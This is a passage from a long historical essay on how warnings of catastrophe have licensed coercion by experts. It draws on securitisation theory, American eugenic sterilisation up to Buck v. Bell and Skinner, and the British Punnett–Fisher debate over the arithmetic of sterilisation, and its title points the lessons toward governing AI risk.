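# How warnings of catastrophe have licensed coercion by experts, and what follows for governing AI risk

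## How a warning becomes a power: the ideas needed to compare the cases

From 1907 onward, American states passed laws under which surgeons sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials had judged unfit to have children. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population's heredity by controlling who had children, gave much the same warning of national decline in America and Britain. Parliament never legalised compulsory sterilisation, so the warning alone cannot explain why American states did.

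Several times since the 1880s, experts have warned governments that a nation, or all of humanity, was in mortal danger. Governments have then given those experts, or programmes based on their claims, power over other people's bodies, movements or work. Eugenics is the best-known case. Cold War civil defence and the campaigns against population growth raise the same issue, and people now dispute whether warnings of human extinction from advanced AI belong with them.

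Comparing these cases requires three terms. Catastrophe framing means presenting a problem as a threat to the survival of a nation, a civilisation or humanity, so that ordinary limits seem too dangerous to keep. Coercive expert control is power to compel people that is either held by specialists or justified mainly by their claimed knowledge. A safeguard is a rule, an institution or an organised refusal that can prevent, stop or repair coercion. It held if it did any of these things, and failed if it existed but did none of them. For example, a court that reviewed a sterilisation order and approved it was a failed safeguard, but if no court could hear the case, that safeguard was absent.

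### Securitisation, step by step

The most developed account of how a warning turns into permission comes from a group of scholars in Copenhagen at the end of the Cold War. They used the term securitisation for the process in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival and exceptional measures become legitimate. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the idea from a 1989 working paper by the political scientist Ole Wæver to *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the 1998 book he wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde.

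The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* applies this idea to the word "security". An official who calls some development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block it.

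The sequence starts with a speaker. Baele and Thomson list political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups, and scientists can be speakers too. The speaker points to something with a claim to survive, which the theorists call the referent object. This is usually the state, but sometimes a national identity, an ecosystem or the human species. The speaker's claim also needs a plot. *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) takes the plot's elements from the 1998 book: a threat to existence, a point of no return and a possible way out. The way out deserves the closest attention because it adds a programme to the description of danger. When a eugenicist who says that the nation's heredity is decaying adds that the decay will soon be irreversible and that surgery can halt it, the eugenicist is asking for a power as well as describing a danger.

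An audience then has to accept the claim. Until it does, the theorists call the claim only a "securitising move", which can fail. This is the least developed part of the theory. In *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) find that the founders left the signs of acceptance vague, and that a speaker often faces several audiences at once. An audience can supply moral support or a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. The formal mandate is the better marker for a comparison that spans more than a century, because a statute, decree or court ruling has a date and a text, whereas public opinion in 1927 is hard to establish.

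The last idea is the exceptional measure. Governments often build severe powers out of ordinary law; Balzacq and his co-authors give the example of the waiting zones inside airports. American sterilisation fits that pattern, since state legislatures passed the laws by ordinary votes and did not need to declare an emergency. The original version of securitisation theory, in which securitisation lifts an issue out of normal politics, can therefore mislead. A more useful test, from the security theorist Rita Floyd in *Symposium introduction*, is whether most reasonable people would find the measure unacceptable if the threat were absent.

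A framing can also win experts attention and new institutions without giving them the power to compel anyone. In 1988 a conference in Toronto described climate change as a threat "second only to a global nuclear war". Allan shows that the science had changed little. Since 1979 the models had put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and the conference offered no new figure. The scientists instead described an uncertain and perhaps catastrophic future. Scientists had already developed that language in the debate over nuclear winter, the hypothesis that dust and smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Governments responded by creating the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a framework treaty, but strong action did not follow.

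### A threat can be both constructed and real

Securitising a danger is a political act, and saying that someone has done it leaves open whether the danger exists. Baele and Thomson explain that securitisation theorists set that question aside and study how people come to perceive a threat. Wæver, for example, accepted that environmental threats might be serious but still argued against calling them security problems. He thought the label brings in the state, the habits of military defence and a division of the world into "us" and "them".

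Readers of this literature easily take "constructed" to mean "invented", and some of its writers have encouraged this. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd in the same symposium, compares the study of securitisation with the study of moral panics, episodes in which a society reacts to some group or behaviour with exaggerated alarm. He observes that researchers in both fields tend to assume, but seldom show, that the alarm was inflated and the response excessive. Floyd makes a related criticism in a separate article, where she calls the Copenhagen scholars' general preference for returning issues to normal politics "impractical in the face of real threats".

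Her alternative is a set of conditions that she adapts from the theory of just war. Exceptional measures are permissible only if

- an objective threat to existence is present;
- the thing under threat deserves protection, which depends on whether it serves basic human needs;
- those who sound the alarm sincerely mean to protect it;
- the expected good exceeds the expected harm;
- the measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

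Floyd also sets conditions on how emergency measures are carried out. The measures must address only the threat in question, aim at the least overall harm, respect certain human rights, and end once the threat is gone. She gives a pervasive and highly lethal infectious disease as an example of a danger that could justify such measures. But Loader quotes her admission that perhaps no actual securitisation has ever met her conditions. He also doubts that officials would apply the test to themselves, because they commonly deny that they are securitising anything.

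Floyd's list is useful for studying history because it separates the danger from the remedy. Eugenicists were wrong about much of the danger, but a correct warning would not have made their remedy acceptable. Because a government can meet a real threat with a useless or cruel measure, proving that the threat is real settles only the first of her conditions. The next warning may still be true even if a past remedy was monstrous.

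### Advice, decision and cover

"Rule by experts" covers arrangements that differ in who is responsible for decisions. In the simplest, specialists report what they know, and elected politicians choose and answer for the choice. Even then, the advice may not influence the choice as much as it appears to. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, argues that organisations use research to improve what they do, to look authoritative, or to support a position they already hold. Officials' behaviour shows which purpose they have. Those who want to improve a policy follow the research closely and have little reason to advertise it, whereas those who want legitimacy publicise their use of research and keep looser ties with the people who produce it. Boswell developed the argument from the European Commission's work on immigration, where civil servants had to justify their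 role to sceptical governments. It also applies to coercive programmes, where the presence of scientists on a board or a letterhead does not prove that their findings shaped what the programme did.

Sometimes specialists do decide the response. *Expert-Led Securitization* (Rubin and Bækkeskov, 2020) compares Denmark and Sweden during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Leading politicians in both countries presented the virus as a security threat in similar terms, then gave public health agencies considerable autonomy over the response. There was little public debate in either country. Sweden's agencies aimed to vaccinate the whole population, while Denmark's made a single offer of vaccine to about a fifth of the Danish population. Experts shaped policy in both countries, but neither country forced anyone to take the vaccine. The comparison shows that similar alarms can lead to very different policies,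 depending on the officials who respond to them. Sweden's campaign also unintentionally increased the number of people with narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder.

Rubin and Bækkeskov add that politicians are glad to hand over decisions that promise little reward and much blame. The same motive also leads politicians to make decisions themselves and use experts to deflect blame. *Just following the science* (Fafard and Cassola, 2023) examined newspaper reports from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom during the Covid-19 pandemic. It found that leaders claimed to be following the science to shield themselves from criticism, at times presenting chief medical officers as the people who had made contested decisions. Boswell (2020), in *The return of the expert*, described the British government early in the pandemic as using expertise as "an insurance policy". Cairney, in *The UK Government's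 COVID-19 Policy*, concludes that ministers who said they were guided by "the science" meant their own scientists, and ignored or excluded many other sources.

Coercive expert control includes both an agency that makes its own decisions and a minister who uses a projection to justify compelling people. It excludes advice alone. The two forms need different safeguards. An agency with delegated power needs outside review and a limited mandate, while a minister who shifts responsibility to advisers needs a parliament or a court that will not accept "the experts told us to" as an answer. Experts can also be part of the safeguard, because a profession whose endorsement would give a programme authority can refuse to endorse it. Lund University's *Sjöstedt on pandemics, securitization, and the importance of functional actors* summarises work by the political scientist Roxanna Sjöstedt on people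 outside formal decision-making who request, pre-empt, endorse or veto the treatment of an issue as a security threat.

### Compelling people and binding firms

The word "control" also covers both coercion of people and regulation of organisations. A state that sterilises a woman, confines a man to an institution or forbids a family to move acts on a person's body, movement or liberty. A state that bans a chemical, requires a licence for a reactor or orders a company to report its accidents limits what an organisation may do. Both use the force of law, but they differ in how fully a mistake can be put right and how well the target can resist. A government can repeal a mistaken ban and compensate the manufacturer, but it cannot give back years of confinement, and surgery to restore fertility often fails. Large firms employ lawyers and lobbyists, whereas the people whom American states sterilised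 were often inmates of public institutions.

The Copenhagen scholars came near this distinction in their argument about the environment. Wæver quotes Buzan's view that it might be better to make producers and consumers count environmental costs than to go on "arming the state with emergency powers derived from an analogy with war". Buzan was contrasting economic remedies with security ones, and his point does not excuse every rule that falls on a business. In practice, rules aimed at firms can also reach individuals. Someone may go to prison for breaking a company's licence conditions, a rule about laboratories can stop a scientist from publishing, and a duty on firms to monitor their customers intrudes on private lives. A workable test is to ask what happens, and to whom, when someone refuses to comply. The rule binds a firm if the worst outcome is a fine or the closure of a product line,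 but it coerces a person if officials may detain, search or operate on someone, whatever the rule is called.

### Five questions, and the choice of cases

E-International Relations suggests asking three questions of any security claim: security for whom, from what and by whom? These questions are mainly about the claim itself. Comparing what followed from such claims requires asking more about power and its limits, and five questions are enough for that comparison.

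1. What was threatened? A nation's heredity, a city under nuclear attack and the survival of the species involve different time scales and different kinds of proof.
2. Who said so? The answer includes their standing as experts and anything they stood to gain.
3. What power did anyone gain? A budget or an advisory committee is not a power to compel.
4. Over whom? The people who bore the compulsion may have had no part in the audience that approved it.
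5. What could stop it? Courts, legislatures, professional bodies and mass refusal all count, including those that existed and did nothing.

The answers mean little if the cases were chosen for their outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts issue forty warnings of catastrophe in a century and governments respond to five of them with coercion. A historian who studies only those five will find coercion every time, although the rate among all warnings is one in eight. The share of coercive programmes that began with a warning, P(warning | coercion), can be close to 1 while the share of warnings that lead to coercion, P(coercion | warning), stays small. Critics of catastrophe framing need the second figure but usually offer evidence for the first. Balzacq and his co-authors note a similar bias in securitisation research towards cases in which the securitising move succeeded. Defenders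 of expert warnings can make the same kind of error by remembering only the warnings that proved correct and led to mild, effective rules.

A handful of cases cannot show how often warnings lead to coercion, because nobody has a complete list of warnings and those that governments ignored tend to leave thin records. The cases can refute the claim that catastrophe framing always ends in coercion. Where two countries heard the same warning and acted differently, comparing them can also show where their responses diverged. Rubin and Bækkeskov chose Denmark and Sweden for that reason. The two societies were alike and so were their leaders' statements, so the researchers looked at the agencies between the leaders and the public.

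Cases without coercion also differ in what they show. If a legislature or the public refused a power that somebody wanted, the case is evidence that a safeguard worked. If the people who raised the alarm never asked for power over the public, the case didn't test any safeguard, but it is evidence that a warning of disaster can come with a remedy that doesn't require such power.

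## Eugenic sterilisation in the United States, 1883 to 1942

### From better breeding to a national danger

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from Greek roots meaning "well-born". He thought people could improve human heredity much as breeders improve plants and animals, and he mainly wanted gifted families to have more children. His American followers focused more on preventing other families from having children. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* recounts that they gained confidence around 1900, when scientists returned to Gregor Mendel's experiments with plants. Mendel had found that some traits pass from parent to offspring in predictable ratios. Eugenicists assumed that poverty, crime and low intelligence were inherited in the same way.

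The alarm centred on people whom doctors called feeble-minded. Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a training school in New Jersey, brought the French Binet-Simon intelligence test to America and coined the word "moron" for adults who scored a mental age of roughly eight to twelve. Such people could pass as normal, so eugenicists thought them more dangerous than people with severe disabilities, and they warned of the "menace of the feeble-minded". Goddard's book *The Kallikak Family* (1912) traced two lines of descent from a soldier of the American Revolution, one through a barmaid whom Goddard believed to be feeble-minded and the other through the soldier's wife. He blamed heredity for the poverty and vice he reported among the barmaid's descendants. The evidence was weak, because the two families had lived in very different conditions and his assistants judged the minds of long-dead people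 from other people's memories.

In 1910 Mrs E. H. Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, founded a research centre for the movement, the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. The Carnegie Institution of Washington took it over in 1918. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office, wrote the campaign's handbook, *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922), which collected every law, veto and court ruling on the subject for legislators and judges. In the introduction, Harry Olson, a Chicago judge, warned that constant "racial degeneracy" would make popular self-government impossible and lead to chaos and finally dictatorship. His argument follows the pattern that securitisation theorists describe, with a threat to democracy, a point of no return, and a way out through confining or sterilising the people who carried the supposed defects. Olson also quoted the economist Irving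 Fisher, who promised that eugenics would lower taxes.

### Surgeons and superintendents

Harry Sharp, the surgeon at the Indiana state reformatory in Jeffersonville, began performing vasectomies on inmates in 1899 and had done 176 by the time the legislature authorised the practice in 1907. Laughlin describes these men as willing, but he advocated sterilisation and they were prisoners awaiting release.

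The Indiana law was the first of its kind in the country. It required every state institution that held "confirmed criminals, idiots, rapists, and imbeciles" to appoint two surgeons, who assessed inmates together with the institution's doctor and managers. If the group thought it inadvisable for an inmate to have children and saw no prospect that the inmate would improve, the surgeons could perform whatever operation they considered safest and most effective. The inmate had no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Sharp operated on another 118 men before Thomas Marshall became governor in 1909 and the operations stopped.

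Fifteen states had passed sterilisation laws by the start of 1922, and most gave the decision to boards of doctors and officials. Under California's 1909 law, an asylum superintendent or prison doctor consulted two state health officials, and any two of the three could approve the surgery. A second law, in 1913, let the state's lunacy commission sterilise patients before releasing them, with or without their consent, and protected everyone involved from lawsuits and prosecution.

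### Governors, voters and judges who said no

Governor Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania had rejected the same idea two years before Indiana adopted it. Teaching American History's *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law* reprints his March 1905 message vetoing a bill "for the prevention of idiocy", which would have let a panel of doctors at each institution choose the operation. Pennypacker wrote that the safest and most effective way to prevent procreation would be to cut off the inmates' heads, and that the bill as written would permit it. Scientists "sometimes need to be restrained", he wrote, because their love of technique can make them lose sight of principles outside their field. Parents had entrusted these children to the state for teaching, and the bill allowed potentially fatal surgery on them without anyone's consent. He also doubted that the plan would work, because many causes of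 idiocy were unknown and inmates under constant watch rarely had children anyway. One institution had had three births in ten years.

Pennypacker denied that the state should do this at all. Most of the officials and judges who later stopped sterilisation laws gave narrower reasons.

| Year | State | Who acted | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Nebraska | Governor, by veto | The law was an experiment at odds with Christian teaching |
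| 1913 | Oregon | Voters, by referendum | No formal ground |
| 1913 | New Jersey | State Supreme Court | Unequal treatment |
| 1918 | Michigan | State Supreme Court | Unequal treatment |
| 1918 | New York | Appellate court | Unequal treatment |
| 1918 | Nevada | Federal court | Unusual punishment |
| 1921 | Indiana | State Supreme Court | No due process |
| 1921 | Oregon | Circuit court | No due process |

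"Unequal treatment" here refers to the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A law that applied only to inmates of public institutions spared people with the same supposed defects who lived at home. "Due process" refers to the same amendment's requirement that the state follow fair procedure before taking away someone's life, liberty or property.

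These safeguards worked. In *Smith v. Board of Examiners of Feeble-Minded* (1913), the New Jersey Supreme Court set aside an order to sterilise Alice Smith, who lived in a state institution for people with epilepsy. According to a University of Vermont history, this was the first time a court had struck down a sterilisation law, and later attempts to revive the law failed. Kersten reports no recorded sterilisations under the New Jersey law.

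But a legislature could fix both constitutional defects by writing a better law, and the judges seldom denied that a state had the power to sterilise people. A Michigan circuit judge called his state's aims commendable and complained that the law covered too few of the feeble-minded. Nebraska's legislature passed another bill two years after the veto, and Oregon's tried again four years after the referendum.

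Laughlin concluded from the rulings that a valid law should not be punitive, should cover a whole class of people wherever they lived, and should give each person a day in court. The model law he published in 1922 met these conditions and greatly expanded the power to sterilise. Under the text reproduced in Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, a "State Eugenicist" with authority to make arrests would survey the whole population for "potential parents of socially inadequate offspring". The socially inadequate classes included people who were blind, deaf, orphaned, homeless or epileptic, as Laughlin himself was. Anyone the official named would get a hearing, a lawyer if necessary, and a jury on request.

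### How Virginia came to write its law

Virginia's sterilisation law grew out of a lawsuit. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reconstructed the law's origins from private letters and the minutes of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, near Lynchburg. The Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, often quoted Goddard in his annual reports and sent staff to him to train in mental testing. Priddy called feeble-mindedness a "blight on mankind" and asked for "radical measures" against it. He also took part in a study for the state legislature which claimed that comprehensive sterilisation could eradicate the condition within two generations, a claim geneticists later disputed.

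In 1916 Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and state senator, wrote a law that allowed the Colony to give patients whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" it thought proper. Priddy took this to include sterilisation. Irving Whitehead, one of the Colony's directors, moved that the board approve the first eight operations.

That autumn the police arrested Willie Mallory at her home in Richmond while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. Officials declared her and two of her daughters feeble-minded and sent them to the Colony, where Priddy sterilised Willie and one daughter, Jessie. George wrote demanding the return of the other daughter, fourteen-year-old Nannie, and Priddy threatened to have him arrested if he wrote such a letter again. George had already hired a lawyer, and a court freed Nannie before she was sterilised, because the officials had ignored the procedure for committing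 her. In a separate suit for damages, the jury accepted Priddy's claim that he had operated on Willie for medical reasons, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising patients until the law changed. A fellow superintendent recalled that the case frightened all of them. Priddy kept operating, but from then on he recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason.

He wanted a law to protect him, but his first bill won only one vote in committee, and the legislators laughed at it. A budget crisis changed their minds. In 1923 the governor told the state hospital board to practise "the most rigid economy", and the board proposed sterilisation to empty beds, since sterilised patients could leave and support themselves. Strode drafted the bill, which passed in March 1924 with two votes against.

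Strode knew why courts had rejected earlier laws, and he designed the procedure to meet their objections. The superintendent had to petition the institution's board, giving sworn reasons, and notify the patient and a guardian. The patient could attend the hearing, and the board had to keep the evidence in writing. Either side could appeal to the county court and then to the state's highest court. Strode told the Colony's board that he now considered the due-process risk negligible. He worried more about unequal treatment, because the law still covered only people in institutions. On his advice, the Colony postponed sterilisations until the courts had ruled on a test case.

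### The case against Carrie Buck

Priddy and the board chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old from Charlottesville, for the test case. Her mother, Emma, was already a patient at the Colony. Carrie had lived with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, since early childhood. She became pregnant in 1923 and later said that the father was the Dobbses' nephew, who had raped her. The Dobbses asked a court to commit her as feeble-minded. She gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March 1924 and entered the Colony in June.

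At the trial that November, Strode had to show that Carrie's supposed defect was hereditary, so he needed evidence about all three generations. Seven of his eleven witnesses had either never met Carrie or would not give an opinion of her mind. Laughlin gave expert testimony in writing without examining her. He took his information about the family from Priddy, who had written that they belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites". The evidence against Vivian, then seven months old, came from a social worker who had compared her with the Dobbses' grandchild, who was three days older. The social worker called Vivian "not quite a normal baby" in court, but the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* notes that she had earlier said several times that she could find no defect in the baby.

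Carrie's lawyer called no witnesses, though he could easily have found some. Lombardo traced school records in which a teacher praised Carrie's conduct and lessons, and she had reached the sixth grade in five years. Vivian later made her school's honour roll before dying of an infection at eight.

The lawyer was Irving Whitehead, the former director who had proposed the Colony's first sterilisations. He and Strode had been friends since boyhood, and the Colony had recently named a building after Whitehead. After the county court ruled against his client, Whitehead reported on the case to the state hospital board, which was on the opposing side. In December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had also upheld the order, he and Strode met the Colony's directors together and told them that the case was "in admirable shape" for the US Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost on purpose.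 The minutes of those meetings are better evidence for this than his weak performance in court, because a merely incompetent lawyer would have had no reason to brief his opponents.

### Holmes's reasoning

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) is only a few paragraphs long. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote it for eight of the nine justices, and Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

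Holmes began with the procedure, which he found so careful that nobody could doubt Carrie Buck had received due process. He then accepted the legislature's declaration that heredity plays an important part in mental defects and the trial court's finding that Buck would probably have defective children. Given both, he reasoned, the justices could not say that grounds for the operation were lacking.

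His main argument was that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to die for it, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State", in order "to prevent our being swamped with incompetence". The comparison with death in battle makes surgery look moderate. He cited no figures to show that the country would be swamped.

He relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 decision in which the Court had upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. He wrote that the principle behind that ruling "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". The analogy fails because Massachusetts fined people five dollars for refusing vaccination, whereas the Colony would operate on Carrie Buck whether she agreed or not. The urgency also differed. Laughlin had himself offered vaccination as a precedent for the state's power, but he wrote that a hereditary condition,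 unlike an epidemic, left ample time to examine each case.

Courts had struck down the laws of three states for treating people unequally, but Holmes dismissed that complaint as the "usual last resort" of constitutional arguments. He said a state could begin with the people in its institutions and admit others as sterilised patients left. Holmes also wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Even Priddy had testified only that Carrie and her mother were morons, a milder category than imbecile on the same scale.

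Whitehead asked for a rehearing, perhaps because of the public protest. For the first time he argued that competent authorities rejected the eugenic theory and that vaccination was nothing like permanent mutilation. The Court refused in October 1927, and the Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilised Carrie Buck nine days later.

### Why every safeguard was present and none worked

Carrie Buck had notice, a hearing, a guardian, a lawyer and three levels of appeal. These protect a patient only if someone in the process wants to contest the order, and the Colony's allies held every role from which someone could have done so. Priddy's own board heard his petition. Robert Shelton, the guardian, hired her lawyer, Whitehead, on the board's instructions, and Whitehead collected more than $1,000 in fees. Shelton was the only guardian for Colony patients for at least ten years, and he sometimes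 represented twenty-five of them at a single sitting.

The appeals could not correct this, because each court worked from the lower court's record. Holmes relied on the trial judge's findings, the trial judge relied on witnesses whom nobody had challenged, and the most eminent of those witnesses relied on Priddy, the superintendent. The Supreme Court therefore treated Priddy's opinion of one family as fact.

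New York had also run a test case, *Osborn v. Thomson*, but there the judge struck down the law. A state board had chosen Frank Osborn, an inmate of the Rome asylum, after what one member testified was a "somewhat superficial examination", and had then asked a court to appoint his lawyer. The Mallorys, who found their own lawyer, got a daughter back. Neither case proves that an honest defence would have stopped Virginia from using its law. Good evidence might well have spared Carrie Buck, but Whitehead did argue unequal treatment before the Supreme Court, and eight justices deferred to the legislature.

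The case also complicates the idea that fear of national decline produced the coercion. Lombardo argues that Priddy cared more about punishing what he saw as sexual immorality than about heredity, and that concern about Virginia's budget did more than eugenic theory to get the law passed. On this account, officials used the science to support a position they already held, which is one of the uses of expertise that Boswell describes. The eugenic warning still mattered because it gave Holmes the public danger he needed to justify the surgery. Neither the wish to save money nor disapproval of an unmarried mother could have justified it in court.

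### What *Skinner* changed, and the total

The ruling removed the legal doubt that had restrained other states. Encyclopedia Virginia counts 8,515 sterilisations in the twenty years to 1927 and almost 28,000 in the following decade. Seven states and Puerto Rico passed their first sterilisation laws in that decade, and other states rewrote theirs on Virginia's model. Cohen reports in *Imbeciles* that slightly more than half of the victims were men before the decision and about two-thirds were women afterwards.

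Fifteen years later, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that prescribed sterilisation for repeat offenders but exempted embezzlers. Oklahoma had tried to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had convictions for robbery and for stealing chickens. The justices ruled that the law treated thieves and embezzlers unequally. They called procreation a basic civil right, which made such laws much harder to defend. But they declined to decide whether sterilisation was a cruel punishment, or whether Skinner should have had a hearing on his heredity. They also left *Buck v. Bell* in place, reasoning that it was different because Virginia's operations could allow confined patients to go free.

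The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck*. When former patients sued Virginia in the 1980s, a federal judge declined to reconsider the old law because the Court had upheld it.

Estimates of the national total run from about 60,000 to 70,000, partly because they cover different years. Lombardo cites nearly 60,000 operations between 1927 and 1964, Wellerstein gives more than 64,000 up to the mid-1960s, and Teaching American History puts the total at almost 70,000 across thirty-one states. California sterilised about 20,000 people, more than any other state. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 between 1927 and 1972, and North Carolina continued its programme until 1977.

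## The arithmetic of eugenics and the countries that chose differently, 1917 to 1945

The US Supreme Court approved Carrie Buck's sterilisation without asking how much such surgery would reduce the disability that eugenicists feared, a question British scientists had been arguing about since 1917. British eugenicists issued more extreme warnings than the American ones, about the fall of civilisations and even the end of humanity, but Parliament refused to legalise eugenic sterilisation. Sweden and Germany adopted it, and a Canadian province came within one vote of doing so.

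### Civilisations in decay

In 1926 Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, published an essay asking whether eugenics could solve the "problem of decay of civilizations". According to Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, Fisher argued that guided evolution might permanently protect society from disaster. He developed the theory in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), which Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) summarise in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. Fisher held that people inherit mental and moral qualities by the same laws as physical ones, and that class differences come largely from inherited ability. Because the higher classes had fewer children, he reasoned, each generation would contain a smaller share of people able to lead, until the civilisation failed. He thought this might explain the fall of Egypt and Babylon. Later data on intelligence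 and family size did not support the simple relationship he assumed.

Other members of the Eugenics Society, the movement's main organisation in Britain, gave similar warnings. Its president Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin, predicted in 1925 that biological decay would bring down civilisation unless eugenic measures limited how many children the unfit had. The biologist Julian Huxley went furthest, saying in the Society's 1936 Galton Lecture that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself" (quoted in Harper).

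Yet Huxley did not expect sterilisation to prevent this. At the end of his lecture *Eugenics and Society*, he called dealing with "defectives" under the existing social system "at best a palliative". He wanted "superior stocks" to have children faster, and argued that this required changing society. Fisher's favourite remedy was family allowances that would encourage the middle and upper classes to have more children. The historian Alex Aylward shows that this plan grew out of Fisher's theory of decay.

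Fisher and Huxley also supported the Society's sterilisation campaign. But the campaign's case rested mainly on the smaller, quantifiable claim that sterilising people whom doctors had certified as "mentally defective" would soon reduce their number.

### Eight thousand years or 17 per cent

Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, made the calculation in 1917 with advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Like almost all geneticists at the time, he assumed that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness. A person would have the condition only if they inherited two faulty copies, one from each parent. A carrier, who had one faulty copy, would be healthy but could pass it on.

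Let q be the proportion of all copies of the gene that are faulty. If people choose partners at random, a child receives two faulty copies with probability q² and exactly one with probability 2q(1 − q). When q is 0.1, 1 person in 100 has the condition and 18 in 100 are carriers.

Now suppose that a state sterilises every affected person before they have children. Carriers make up 2q(1 − q) of the remaining 1 − q² of the population, and they pass on the faulty copy half the time. In the next generation the frequency is therefore q(1 − q)/(1 − q²), which simplifies to q/(1 + q). Repeating the step for n generations from a starting frequency q₀ gives

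qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀)

| Generations of sterilisation | Gene frequency (q) | Affected people per 10,000 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 25 | 75% |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 | 99% |
| 306 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The fall slows because surgery stops only affected people from passing on faulty copies. They have a tenth of all the faulty copies in the population at the start, but only a hundredth after ninety generations. Healthy carriers have the rest.

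Punnett calculated that successive tenfold reductions would take 22, 68 and 216 generations. Starting from an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded, he wrote that reducing the rate to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of sterilisation put his figures in their pamphlets and cited them at a British Medical Association debate in 1923.

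Fisher replied the next year in the Society's journal. He kept Punnett's assumptions but gave the percentage fall after each generation (Aylward and McGuire, 2025, *Defective data*). He calculated that sterilisation would reduce the number of affected people by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. Starting from Punnett's lower figure of 3 in 1,000, he put the first generation's fall at over 11 per cent, although the formula gives about 10.

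Fisher then argued that the real fall would be faster, because Punnett was wrong to assume random mating. Fisher thought that feeble-minded people were far more likely than others to have children with a feeble-minded partner. If so, affected people would carry more of the faulty gene copies, and sterilization would stop more of those copies from being passed on.

### What each presentation hid

Punnett counted in tenfold steps, which hid how much of the fall in the number of affected people comes early. His figures imply a generation of about 32 years, so the number would drop by two-fifths in roughly a century.

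Fisher's percentage did not show how many operations would be needed. On his assumptions, a state would sterilise 100 people in every 10,000 to have 17 fewer affected people in the next generation, or nearly six operations for each case prevented. The figure also depended on sterilising everyone affected, whereas the Eugenics Society was asking for a voluntary law.

Both calculations assumed that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness, which Fisher himself did not believe. He wrote in the same article that several genes might each cause it and that many others probably affected borderline cases. If a hundred different recessive genes each affected 1 person in 10,000, the total would still be 1 in 100, but q for each gene would be only 0.01. A generation of sterilisation would then reduce the number of cases by about 2 per cent instead of 17. Where the cause was an infection or an injury at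 birth, sterilisation would make no difference.

The evidence for non-random mating was weak too. Fisher took it from Henry Goddard, the American psychologist who wrote *The Kallikak Family*. Historians have since found confirmation bias and fabrication in Goddard's research.

Doctors in institutions had a simpler test: looking at the patients' parents. Under Punnett's assumptions, about 19 in every 100 affected people should have had at least one affected parent. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who advised the Central Association for Mental Welfare, put the real figure at about 5 in 100. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported that very few of the 2,500 patients at one of the county's institutions had parents whom a doctor could have certified. He wrote that most of the parents were "decent self-supporting members of the community" and that no sterilisation law would apply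 to them.

The Eugenics Society nevertheless centred its campaign on Fisher's figure. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet to impress doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two. In July 1930 Mallet called the estimate one of the Society's chief weapons. Tredgold called it an "absurdity", and by October most of the campaign committee was afraid to mention it. Fisher then said he had only meant to correct a misleading use of Punnett's article, and the committee left the number out of its next pamphlet. Mallet's request fits Boswell's account of organisations that use research to look authoritative. His attempt failed because doctors with experience of the patients were willing to contradict a famous statistician in public.

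### Whether better genetics ended eugenics

Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, find that the careers of leading British geneticists do not fit the comforting and common belief that eugenics declined because scientists discovered how complicated heredity is.

Punnett, a committed eugenicist, responded to his calculation by suggesting that the healthy carriers be found and their reproduction restricted as well. With q at 0.1, this would have extended the programme from 1 per cent of the population to 19 per cent. Penrose (1946) later estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect, so a policy aimed at carriers could have applied to most of the population.

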